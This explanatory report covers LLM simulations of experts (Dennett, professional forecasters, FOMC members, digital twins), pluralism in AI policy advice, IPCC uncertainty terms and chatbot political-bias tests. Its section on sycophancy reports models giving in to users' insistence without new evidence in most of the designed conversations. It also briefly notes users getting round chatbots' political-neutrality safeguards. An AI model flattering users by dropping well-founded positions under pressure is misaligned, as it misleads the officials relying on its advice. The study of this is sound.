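Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) describe an early fine-tuning experiment in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model far weaker than current ones, on the works of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and then the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without selecting the best ones. They then asked 425 people to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

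The 25 experts on Dennett's work identified his answer 51 percent of the time, according to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023). If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize it, with a one-in-five chance of being right, they recognized it about 39 percent of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51). Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected them to do much better. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance.

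The experiment tested whether the answers sounded like Dennett, so an answer could pass and still make a claim he would have rejected. For a policy adviser, the result for ordinary participants matters most, because few officials know an economist's work well enough to notice a false attribution.

### Simulated forecasters

Forecasts are easier to score than philosophical views. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys about forty professional forecasters every quarter. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) wrote a persona for each participant using public information about their education, jobs, employers and countries of origin. They gave these personas to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, along with the economic data available at the time of each survey and the median forecasts from earlier surveys.

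The simulated forecasts were often more accurate than the real ones. The model's year-ahead predictions of the three-month Treasury bill rate were off by 1.15 percentage points on average, compared with 1.21 for the forecasters. This accuracy is useful for forecasting, but a faithful simulation would have reproduced the forecasters' mistakes. The researchers couldn't check whether each simulated forecaster matched the real one because the survey publishes forecasts without names. They compared the distributions instead and found many significant differences in spread and shape.

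The biographies contributed little. The paper's introduction reports that removing them raised errors on real GDP by 4 to 15 percent, but for most variables the change was small and not statistically significant. When the researchers also removed the current data and the earlier median forecasts, errors on real GDP rose by 53 to 757 percent. The model's accuracy therefore came much more from information that included real people's forecasts than from imitating particular people.

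Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, tested personas on a much larger scale. They took 2,368 descriptions of economic experts from a public collection and had GPT-4o play each expert in 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. They also ran 100 forecasts per round without a persona, keeping everything else the same. Average errors with and without personas differed by 0.01 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

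The 2,368 personas also barely disagreed. For inflation in the following year, the standard deviation of their forecasts was typically 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for the human panel. But the researchers had removed any persona descriptions that expressed an opinion, such as scepticism about central banks. Personas with strong views might have disagreed more, so the study is better evidence about job descriptions than about schools of thought.

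### What a person's own answers add

The best results come from a study that gave the model people's past answers. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) used a survey in which chief financial officers (CFOs) rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predict 6,075 responses given between 2002 and 2025, and compared each prediction with the executive's actual answer. The model could receive a profile of the executive and the company, web search restricted to earlier dates, and up to 12 of the executive's previous scores with its own earlier predictions.

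To see what each part contributed, they repeated the predictions for 3,594 responses with parts of the prompt removed:

| Information in the prompt | Variation in answers explained |
|---|---|
| Profile, web search or both | about 10% |
| Past answers only | 31% |
| Past answers and profile | 36% |
| All of it | 38% |

Past answers also restored most of the disagreement. The standard deviation of the predictions was 90 percent of the real one for executives with a history in the survey, compared with only 26 percent for those who were new to it.

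Among executives who had also answered the previous survey, the model's predictions added information even after the researchers controlled for their previous answers. But most of the variation remained unexplained, and Graham and colleagues do not claim that the model reasons as the executives do. They also warn that predictions would probably get worse if executives stopped answering the survey, since the model would have no new answers to use.

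### Central-bank committees

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, has twelve voting members who explain their views in public. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs for Monetary Policy Decision* (2025) criticizes earlier forecasting research for treating the committee as a single actor. *MiniFed* (2024) describes an early simulation of individual members, in which a language model wrote the personas from past speeches and meeting transcripts.

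The largest test covers 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, gave each simulated member a biography, a summary of the member's policy leanings, recent speeches and current economic data. A simulated meeting works as follows:

1. Each member privately recommends an interest rate.
2. The members discuss the economy in turn, with junior members speaking first so that senior ones don't sway them.
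3. Each member states a preferred rate in light of the discussion.
4. The chair proposes a rate, revises it if enough members object, and calls a vote.

The simulated decisions were off by 8.3 basis points on average (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The real committee changed rates at only 74 of the meetings, so always predicting no change would have been off by about 12.6 basis points. At those 74 meetings, the simulation got the direction right 92 percent of the time.

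These figures measure how well the simulation predicted the committee's decision, not each member's view. If one simulated member's preferred rate is half a point too high and another's is half a point too low, the errors can cancel out. The prompts also contained recent speeches and news, which may have signalled the decision in advance.

Kazinnik and Sinclair next simulated a scenario with high inflation and a weak economy. Replacing four of the twelve members with historical "hawks", who tend to favour higher rates, changed the year-end rate by 168 basis points. Nobody can check that number against a real committee, and it is probably too large if the simulated hawks are caricatures.

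Simulating judges would be a stricter test, because many courts publish each judge's vote and reasons. A researcher could simulate individual judges on cases decided after the model's training data ended, then compare the simulated votes and arguments with the real ones.

### Five distortions

A simulation of a specific person is often called a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created twins of 1,784 members of the US public by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then put new questions to both the people and their twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation.

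The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the prompt contained only demographic details and 0.08 when it contained nothing about the person. The twins' average error was about 25 percent of the answer scale, the same as with demographics alone. Random answers were off by 37 percent.

Correlation can improve while the size of the errors stays the same. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins that both answer 3 are each off by one point, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5. But only the second pair shows which person gave the higher rating.

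The table gives the five distortions they found and what each might look like on a simulated panel of economists.

| Distortion | Evidence from the twins | Possible effect on a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes | Dissenters drift towards the model's usual answer |
| Stereotyping | Answers were closer to those of demographic personas than to the real people's | Every Chicago economist opposes regulation |
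| Uneven accuracy | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics | Economists with unusual views get the worst simulations |
| Ideological bias | Twins were more trusting of other people and more accepting of hiring algorithms | The panel favours policies that the real economists doubt |
| Excessive rationality | Twins tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions | Simulated economists know studies that the real ones never read |

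The correlation is weak partly because people are hard to predict. The researchers trained a conventional machine-learning model on other participants' answers to each new question, and even with data from 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Switching the twins to other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't beat the best GPT-4.1 version, which reached 0.23.

The CFO predictions did much better, with a correlation of about 0.56 from past answers alone. This is probably because the executives had answered the same question before, while the twins were given new ones. An economics panel votes on a different proposition each time, so simulating its members is more like the twins' task, unless the panel has already voted on something very similar.

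### Correcting the twins

Twins can be useful even when their answers are wrong, if they get the relationships between questions right. Suppose simulated economists who favour a higher top tax rate also tend to favour a higher minimum wage. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, learn such patterns from the twins and apply them to real people's earlier answers. In the version that worked best overall, they choose weights βⱼ to minimize

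(1/n) Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼx̃ᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

where x̃ᵢⱼ is twin i's answer to old question j, ỹᵢ is its answer to the new question, n is the number of twins, and λ discourages large weights. The prediction for the real person is then Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is that person's own answer to old question j.

Suppose the weights for predicting support for a minimum wage rise are 0.5 on the top tax rate and 0.3 on rent control, with answers measured in standard deviations from the average. An economist who is one standard deviation above average on tax and one below on rent control gets a prediction of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, slightly more supportive than average. The prediction doesn't directly use the answer from that economist's twin, so it can be above average even if the twin strongly opposed the rise.

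On film ratings, this method raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.52, while putting the same past ratings in the model's prompt raised it only to 0.41. Fan and colleagues also tested 13 kinds of twin built from the survey that supplied Peng and colleagues' participants, and the best correction for each improved the correlation by 11 to 417 percent. The model that improved most had been fine-tuned on 500 other people's answers. Its correlation rose from 0.06, the lowest of the 13 before correction, to 0.30, the highest afterwards. A correlation of 0.30 explains only about 9 percent of the variation in people's answers.

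A small panel makes the correction harder. One term in the researchers' error bound is proportional to √(m/(nS)), where m is the number of old questions, n is the number of twins, and S is the number of replies averaged for each twin. With 500 old propositions and forty twins, a developer would need many replies per twin to keep this term small. Averaging 100 replies instead of one would make it ten times smaller. But extra replies can't correct a pattern that the twins have wrong. If the simulated economists follow party lines more strictly than the real ones, the correction will carry over that exaggeration.

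### Schools of thought

Schools of thought are especially easy to caricature. Monetarism is a theory about money and inflation and implies nothing in particular about minimum wages. But a model asked for the monetarist view of a minimum-wage rise may well argue against it because Friedman did. An official reading the answer would then mistake Friedman's opinion for a conclusion of the theory.

Members of real schools also disagree with each other a lot, since the spectrum from interventionist to free-market that Van Gunten and colleagues found explains little of the variation in economists' votes. If ten simulated free-market economists vote the same way on every proposition, the simulation exaggerates how much the school agrees. Raising the sampling temperature would only add random variation.

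A developer could simulate several members of a school from their past votes, instead of writing one persona for the whole school, and check the predicted split against votes left out of the prompts. For a school without such records, the model could describe where its members agree and differ, citing their work.

### Changing views and hindsight

People also change their minds, or apply the same principles to new circumstances. Kazinnik and Sinclair describe Kevin Warsh, nominated in January 2026 to chair the Federal Reserve, as an inflation hawk by doctrine who nevertheless favoured rate cuts that April. A simulation of him based only on the label "hawk" would probably have produced the wrong rate. Kazinnik and Sinclair's program classifies each member's speeches by policy stance, gives recent ones the most weight and flags sudden shifts. A simulation of any living economist needs something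 similar, and should show the user the date of the latest evidence it used.

Simulating someone's past views has the opposite problem, because the model may know what happened next. A simulated economist from 2006 who warns about mortgage lending may be drawing on what the model has read about the 2008 financial crisis. Researchers usually tell the model to ignore later events, and have checked in several ways whether it does:

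- Graham and colleagues set a cutoff of 14 February 2020 for one survey. The simulated executives were no less optimistic than before, although the pandemic was about to cause a global slump. This is encouraging, but it is only one quarter.
- Hansen and colleagues asked their model to recall past economic figures. Its errors on real GDP were 38 times as large as when it forecast the current quarter from data. But a model can forget the exact figure and still remember that there was a recession.
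- Kazinnik and Sinclair found that their model could often recall the committee's real decisions. Even so, the simulation's average error was 8.2 basis points on meetings before the model's training data ended and 9.1 on later ones, so memory doesn't seem to explain its accuracy.

### Consent and misattribution

Dennett cooperated with the project that imitated him, but most economists whom a chatbot can imitate have never agreed to this. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel, who describe the pilot models, also discuss the legal and ethical questions that digital replicas raise.

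Predicting a central banker's vote is hard to object to, since commentators do it all the time and officials should expect people to analyse their public statements. But a first-person paragraph in Warsh's style can pass for something Warsh said, whereas a commentator's prediction is clearly the commentator's own. If someone copied the paragraph without its label, investors might act on it. An academic imitated in this way could become known for a view they reject.

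Kazinnik and Sinclair call their simulated chair "simWarsh", which makes readers less likely to confuse it with the real person. Hansen and colleagues did not publish the names of the forecasters behind their personas, since the survey promises anonymity. A policy adviser could also avoid the first person and write, "Based on votes up to 2025, Autor would probably disagree." Readers can check that prediction, especially if the adviser links to the votes. The adviser should never put simulated words in quotation marks next to a real name. Living experts should have a simple way to remove a simulation of themselves.

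### Argument or testimony

Defenders of simulation can reply that an argument can be sound even if its author is unreliable. Suppose a simulated Friedman argues that employers would respond to a higher minimum wage by cutting hours instead of jobs, so the damage wouldn't show up in employment figures. An official can check this against data on hours worked. If the argument is sound, it doesn't matter whether Friedman would have made it. Peng and colleagues similarly suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies of people.

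The claim that Friedman would have opposed this particular rise is different, because the official is meant to give weight to Friedman's judgment. The claim is useful only if the simulation is reliable, and the evidence for that is weak unless the model has the person's past answers to a very similar question.

Users may not separate an argument from the name attached to it. Javdani and Chang found that famous names sway even economists, and officials are probably swayed at least as much, so attributing an argument to a simulated Friedman would give it undue authority. The adviser can avoid this by presenting the argument without the name.

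A poor imitation can do harm even when no expert is named. If the model argues weakly against the rise, an official who rejects its argument may believe that opponents have no better one. Developers can test for this by giving economists who oppose the rise a mixture of real and simulated arguments, unlabelled, and asking which they would defend. This requires the economists to judge the content, whereas Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked participants to spot the real author, which a good imitation of style can prevent.

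## One recommendation, a reported distribution or a choice of perspectives

An AI adviser could give an official a misleading answer even if it knew how all forty economists voted on the minimum-wage rise, what each forecasts and why they disagree. Suppose the official asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage by 10 percent. The adviser could recommend the rise, report that half the economists support it, or ask about the official's priorities and answer from that perspective. Each reply suits some kinds of question, and the official's question combines several.

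### Three kinds of pluralism

In their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model can represent more than one view. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | On car-free streets |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a stated population does | Answers "expand broadly" half the time if half the population would |
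| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a stated perspective | Puts access for people with limited mobility first and works out what follows |
| Overton | Covers the range of reasonable answers in one response | Sets out broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change |

The third kind takes its name from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

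A reply that reports how the economists split is close to an Overton response that also states how many experts support each answer. Despite the similar name, such a reply is not an example of distributional pluralism.

### Sampling hides the split

Distributional pluralism describes a model's replies to many users, so it is a poor guide to what the model should tell any one of them. Suppose 1,000 officials ask about the minimum wage, and the model draws each reply at random in proportion to economists' answers. About 500 officials will read that the experts' answer is "agree", 300 that it is "disagree" and 200 that it is "uncertain", but none will learn from the reply that economists are divided.

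An official who asks twice will get two different answers 62 percent of the time (1 − 0.5² − 0.2² − 0.3²). The official would have to ask about a hundred times to estimate, within ten percentage points, the share of experts who agree. A model that reports the split gives all 1,000 officials the same information in one sentence.

Sampling also lowers accuracy when a question has a correct answer. Suppose the evidence gives a 70 percent chance that a law reduced employment. Over many such questions, a model that always gives the likelier answer is right 70 percent of the time. A model that samples its answers with the same 70 and 30 percent probabilities is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

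Sampling is useful for simulating a population, for instance to test a survey before paying to run it. When thousands of officials rely on the same adviser, sampling could also keep one mistaken recommendation from spreading to all of them, because the answers would vary. But some officials would then get an answer that the adviser rates as less likely to be right, without being told. Officials who can see the split may also choose differently from one another, but they would do so for their own reasons.

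### When one recommendation is enough

The official has to make a decision, and if an adviser declines to recommend one, the minimum wage stays where it is, so declining is not neutral in practice. A list of views leaves the official to weigh them, which is the hardest step, and the official probably has less time and training than the people who wrote the studies. Wu and Bodhwani accept that merging judgments can be useful when a system must choose an action. A recommendation can also turn out to be wrong, which makes the adviser easier to hold to account than one that only says experts differ.

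Listing views can also mislead through false balance, which means presenting a weakly supported view as equal to a well-supported one. If 38 of 40 economists accept a claim and the adviser gives each side a paragraph, a reader could easily assume the profession is evenly divided.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that Overton pluralism can produce false balance if developers set the range of reasonable answers badly. Under their definition, an answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Popularity is a sensible test for value judgments, but it could also make an unsupported belief about employment count as reasonable because many people hold it. A policy adviser should therefore require evidence for factual claims and use public support only to judge whether positions about values are reasonable.

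Developers could instead require a minimum number of supporters, but small panels make this unreliable. Suppose a view needs two supporters among the forty economists. If 5 percent of the profession holds it, a randomly chosen panel will have fewer than two supporters 40 percent of the time.

Roger Pielke, who studies how scientists advise governments, contrasts "tornado politics" with "abortion politics" in *The Honest Broker* (2007) to show when one recommendation is enough. People in the path of a tornado all want to survive, so once they know it is coming, the advice to take shelter follows. People who disagree about abortion want different things, and science can't resolve conflicting values, as the economist David Pannell points out in *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007).

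If an official asks which of two payment systems would deliver the same benefit with fewer errors, the AI should give one answer. A question about the minimum wage is harder because it also involves a value judgment.

### Advocates and honest brokers

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke describes four roles for experts:

- A pure scientist does research and stays out of policy.
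- A science arbiter answers factual questions for a decision-maker.
- An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one option.
- An honest broker clarifies the options, or adds new ones, and leaves the choice to the decision-maker.

Pielke also describes stealth issue advocates, who push for a policy while claiming only to report the science. An AI adviser would be doing this if it justified recommending the minimum-wage rise by saying "the research supports it". Research can estimate the job losses but can't show that they are acceptable. The adviser could avoid stealth advocacy by stating that its recommendation gives more weight to raising low pay than to avoiding job losses.

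Pielke considers open advocacy essential to a healthy democracy. An economist who campaigns for a higher minimum wage has opponents who campaign against it, but if a whole government uses the same AI adviser, officials may not hear a competing recommendation.

An honest broker does more than an Overton-pluralistic model, because the broker also offers options that the question left out. If asked about a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage, the model would set out the cases for and against it. A broker might add a smaller rise, different minimums for different regions, or a tax credit for low-paid workers. Pielke compares the role to a travel website, which shows people possible destinations without recommending one.

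But a travel website has to decide which flights to list first. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* defends an alternative from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought all analysis serves some interests and values more than others. Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan" admits this and still tries to help people solve a problem together. On this view, an AI adviser should disclose who chose its options instead of claiming to be neutral.

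Pielke also concedes that one person can rarely be an honest broker on a heated subject, and recommends committees. Gürdal and Torul found that models agree with each other far more than economists do, so consulting several companies' chatbots would be a poor substitute for a committee.

### What a reported split leaves out

Reporting the split shows an official how much experts disagree, which a recommendation alone does not. If twenty economists favour raising the minimum wage, eight are uncertain and twelve are against, a minister should expect serious opposition from experts whether or not the wage goes up. Anyone with access to the votes can check the numbers. Reporting the split also makes it harder for the adviser to pass off its own values as expertise.

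The split doesn't show which side has better evidence, though. All twenty supporters could be relying on one study, while the twelve opponents rely on five independent ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reducing false balance by stating the "support or certainty" for each answer. The answer with more support can be the less certain one, so an adviser should give both.

An accurate total can also hide large errors within groups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other supporting an option. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the 50 percent total exactly. If the groups were labour economists and trade economists, an official who gave more weight to the field that specialises in the question would draw the wrong conclusion. The adviser should report the split by field when the groups are large enough, and developers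 should test those figures separately.

A reported majority can also influence the people who read it. An official in a hurry may adopt the leading answer, treating the reported split as a recommendation. Economists may read it too, and if five of the eight uncertain economists adopt the leading answer, the next survey will show 25 in favour, 3 uncertain and 12 against. Support will have risen from 50 to 62.5 percent without any new evidence, and the adviser will report a larger lead to its next users.

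The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has faced a similar problem among its own authors. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) suggests that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them as a group. Developers should likewise collect economists' votes on a question before the adviser publishes anything about the panel's views on it.

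### How the IPCC separates agreement from evidence

IPCC authors also keep headcounts separate from evidence. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. A finding can therefore have high agreement and limited evidence, for instance if everyone accepts the conclusion of a single small study.

Authors can combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". When they can estimate a probability, they use a different set of terms for likelihood:

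| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence is how well founded a finding is, and likelihood is how probable an outcome is. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. An economist who knows nothing about a new policy might also put its chance of success at 50 percent, but that number would mean very little. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

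How authors should state a finding depends on how much they know. If they can't tell whether an effect is positive or negative, they should describe what would lead to each result. If they know only the direction, they should give it and, where possible, their confidence in it. If they can estimate a range, they should give it with its probability. If they have a full probability distribution, they should present that. An AI adviser could apply the same rules when describing how a minimum-wage rise affects teenage employment.

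Several of their other rules would also suit a policy adviser. Authors should judge a condition separately from its consequence. An economist might be very sure that jobs will disappear if employers can't raise prices, but think employers probably can. Authors should consider describing a risk in both directions, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, because people react to the two differently. They should report unlikely outcomes that would do great harm. When the evidence is overwhelming, they can state a finding as fact.

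The last rule helps prevent false balance. Bloomberg News' *When Climate Scientists Speak With Certainty, History Is Made* describes how the IPCC's language about the human role in global warming grew stronger, from "very likely" in 2007 to "extremely likely" in 2013 and "unequivocal" in 2021.

The system has weaknesses. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* points out that readers translate such words into very different numbers, so an adviser should print the numbers next to the words. According to *Confident likely or both*, the difference between the scales is also still unclear. Some authors use likelihood for the result of a calculation and confidence for how far they trust it, while others use the two interchangeably.

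Governments can also exploit careful language. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the IPCC's terms, describes how Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to "unequivocally" when governments met to approve the 2021 report, and slowed the meeting by demanding numbers. A lobbyist could use an adviser's "medium confidence" in the same way. The chapter adds that the scales push aside research that doesn't fit them, such as small anthropological studies. Advice on minimum wages could leave out a cleaner's account of unpaid hours for the same reason.

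### Choosing a perspective without hearing only agreement

Economists have no special authority over how to weigh higher pay against lost work, which is a good reason to let officials choose the values themselves. A steerable adviser could work out what those values imply, though someone still has to decide which perspectives it offers. It could also show officials how the proposal looks to their opponents, if it can represent the opponents' views faithfully.

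A more serious danger is that the adviser will tell officials what they already think. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, distinguish a model's answers across all users from its answers to someone who has stated a view. Suppose 100 officials consult an adviser. Fifty favour the rise, twenty are unsure and thirty oppose it, and the adviser agrees with each of them. Its replies split 50, 20 and 30 percent, matching the economists' votes. It would get a perfect score on a test of distributional pluralism, even though no official has read an objection to their own view.

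Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a model should do three things in each conversation:

- **Scoping:** acknowledge that a view is one of several, or that it has limits.
- **Signalling:** point out when the user's view conflicts with the evidence or with other reasonable views.
- **Repair:** change position because of new evidence, a new argument or a value it had not considered, and not because the user insists.

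The researchers wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a claim, gets a reply, and then demands agreement without offering new evidence. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73 percent of them. OpenAI's older GPT-4o did so in 81 percent of a sample of 100. Independent annotators judged that Claude had a principled reason for only 18 percent of its changes in position.

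These figures don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The prompts were designed to apply pressure, and in a third of them the user's original claim was broadly correct. The annotators also had to count doubtful cases as giving in to the user, which probably made the models look worse.

Another problem is that the paper's reported average overall score of 0.21 can't be right unless it leaves out many of the conversations. The score multiplies ratings for scoping, signalling and repair, none of which can exceed 1, so its average can't be higher than the share of replies that include scoping. Only 11.6 percent of Claude's second replies included it.

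Someone also has to decide what counts as a principled reason. An official might persuade the adviser to change a recommendation by describing what happened in one town after the last rise. A strict annotator would want a published study, while another would accept the testimony. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their standard reflects their academic training and suggest reporting results under several standards.

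Policy advice is simpler to check, because an official's values should change the recommendation but not the estimates. A developer can ask the same question as a supporter of the rise and then as an opponent. If the forecast of job losses changes, the adviser is flattering the user. If an official insists that no jobs will be lost, the adviser should keep its estimate. If the official explains that higher pay matters more to them than the adviser had assumed, the adviser should revise its recommendation and say why. Vishwarupe and colleagues also want chat interfaces to show a model's earlier position next to the new one, so that users can see what changed.

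### A mixed answer on the minimum wage

A mixed answer would give estimates for facts, report the spread of expert views on unsettled forecasts, and make recommendations that depend on stated values. For example, an answer about the minimum wage might contain the following (the figures are invented).

The adviser gives one answer to each factual question. The proposal has no exemption for small firms, and one worker in twelve earns less than the new minimum. The adviser links to the bill and the official statistics, and doesn't mention how many economists agree.

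Twenty-four economists expect teenage employment to be about 0.5 percent lower in two years than it would be without the rise, and sixteen expect it to be about 2.5 percent lower. The adviser reports the forecast as a distribution, showing both groups and rating the evidence behind each view. It doesn't lead with the average of 1.3 percent, which nobody on the panel expects.

The recommendation depends on the largest fall in teenage employment that the official would accept in return for the higher pay:

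| Largest acceptable fall | If the fall is 0.5% | If the fall is 2.5% | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose the rise |
| 1% | Support | Oppose | Depends on the forecast |
| 3% | Support | Support | Support the rise |

Therefore, only officials whose limit lies between 0.5 and 2.5 percent need to know which group of economists is right about jobs before they decide. Officials could not have learned this from a single recommendation or from the split of votes.

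An official with a limit of 1 percent needs to know the probability p that the more pessimistic group is right. The expected fall is then

0.5(1 − p) + 2.5p = 0.5 + 2p percent

If the official cares only about the expected fall, the rise is acceptable when p is below 0.25. Sixteen of the forty economists are pessimists, so using the headcount as the probability would give p = 0.4, and the adviser would recommend against the rise. But if the pessimists all rely on one disputed study, p might be only 0.1. The expected fall would then be 0.7 percent, and the adviser should recommend the rise. Someone has to judge the evidence to choose between these values of p, and the adviser should show the official how the recommendation changes with p.

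The mixed answer also requires other judgments. A developer who dislikes a finding could classify it as an unsettled forecast, or present a favourable assumption as a fact. Asking only about teenage employment leaves out prices, profits and working hours, and it doesn't help an official who objects to governments setting wages at all. If officials don't state their priorities, the adviser should show them the whole table instead of guessing those priorities from their party.

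Shortening the answer also takes judgment, since many officials will read only the first few lines. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke describes a preliminary study by Galiani and colleagues, who used language models to compare IPCC summaries for policymakers with the longer technical summaries behind them. The shorter versions put more emphasis on the severe end of the reported ranges, by 4 to 13 percent of the largest shift the scale allowed. Pielke is not a neutral source, because he has accused the IPCC of stealth advocacy, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology. Still, a developer could similarly compare an AI adviser's opening lines with its full answer.

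*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) recommends naming a person who is accountable for each decision a model contributes to. For a decision on the minimum wage, that person would be the minister. Someone at the developer should also be accountable for which claims the AI adviser treated as settled and which consequences it left out.

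## How chatbots answer contested policy questions

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested whether chatbots give both sides of political disputes. It put 30 questions to six models, and human coders recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports how often each model gave only the left-leaning side:

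| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers, Claude in 57 percent and GPT-5.5 in 17 percent.

The newspaper had told the models to use no more than 30 words. An answer can mention both sides in 26: "A higher minimum wage would raise pay for many low-paid workers but could put some of them out of work, and economists disagree about how many." But a model that begins by endorsing one side has little room left for the other.

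*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* repeated the test on two of the models and removed the restrictions one at a time. The first row gives the newspaper's own results:

| Test conditions | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

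The last row includes only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes, for example, a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

An answer can mention both sides and still favor one. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored the answers in the last row by a stricter standard, under which 73 percent of GPT-5.5's and 30 percent of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. One of these models had matched 178 of the newspaper's 180 original labels, but those labels recorded only which sides an answer mentioned, which is much easier to judge than whether it favors one.

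Scoring answers on the left-right scale can also penalize accuracy. Most economists think tariffs usually do economic harm, but a coder may count the same answer from a chatbot as left-leaning.

### What the companies ask for

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If asked, it should make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms their supporters would accept. Anthropic has also trained its models not to take sides on subjects such as gun control and immigration. An official who asked Claude about the minimum wage should therefore get arguments rather than a recommendation. However, developers who build products on Claude can set different rules, so a government could set up an adviser that recommends policies.

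OpenAI's rules are similar. Under those from February 2025, which thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the model should assume an objective point of view and present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the aim as objectivity by default, with the user in control. Meta wanted Llama 4 to explain both sides of a contentious issue without favouring some views over others.

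Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that most had safeguards against taking political positions, but that users could easily get round them. The exceptions were Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's exception for consensus matters most for policy advice. It allows Claude to state a well-supported finding plainly, without inventing an opposing view. But someone has to decide whether a consensus exists, and a model that misjudges how economists are split will apply the exception to the wrong questions.

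### How the companies test themselves

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of a question that has several legitimate sides
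- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1 percent of the political ones could show signs of bias.

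Anthropic tests whether a model treats opposite requests alike. It might ask for an essay defending one party's healthcare policy and then for an essay defending the other's. A model loses points if one essay has three detailed paragraphs and the other only a few bullet points. On 1,350 such pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97 percent of the time, Grok 4 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 percent, GPT-5 89 percent and Llama 4 66 percent. The comparison probably favours Claude, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

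A model can do well on this test without giving both sides in any single answer. Two equally persuasive one-sided essays would get full marks, but an official who asked for only one would not see the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35 percent of its responses.

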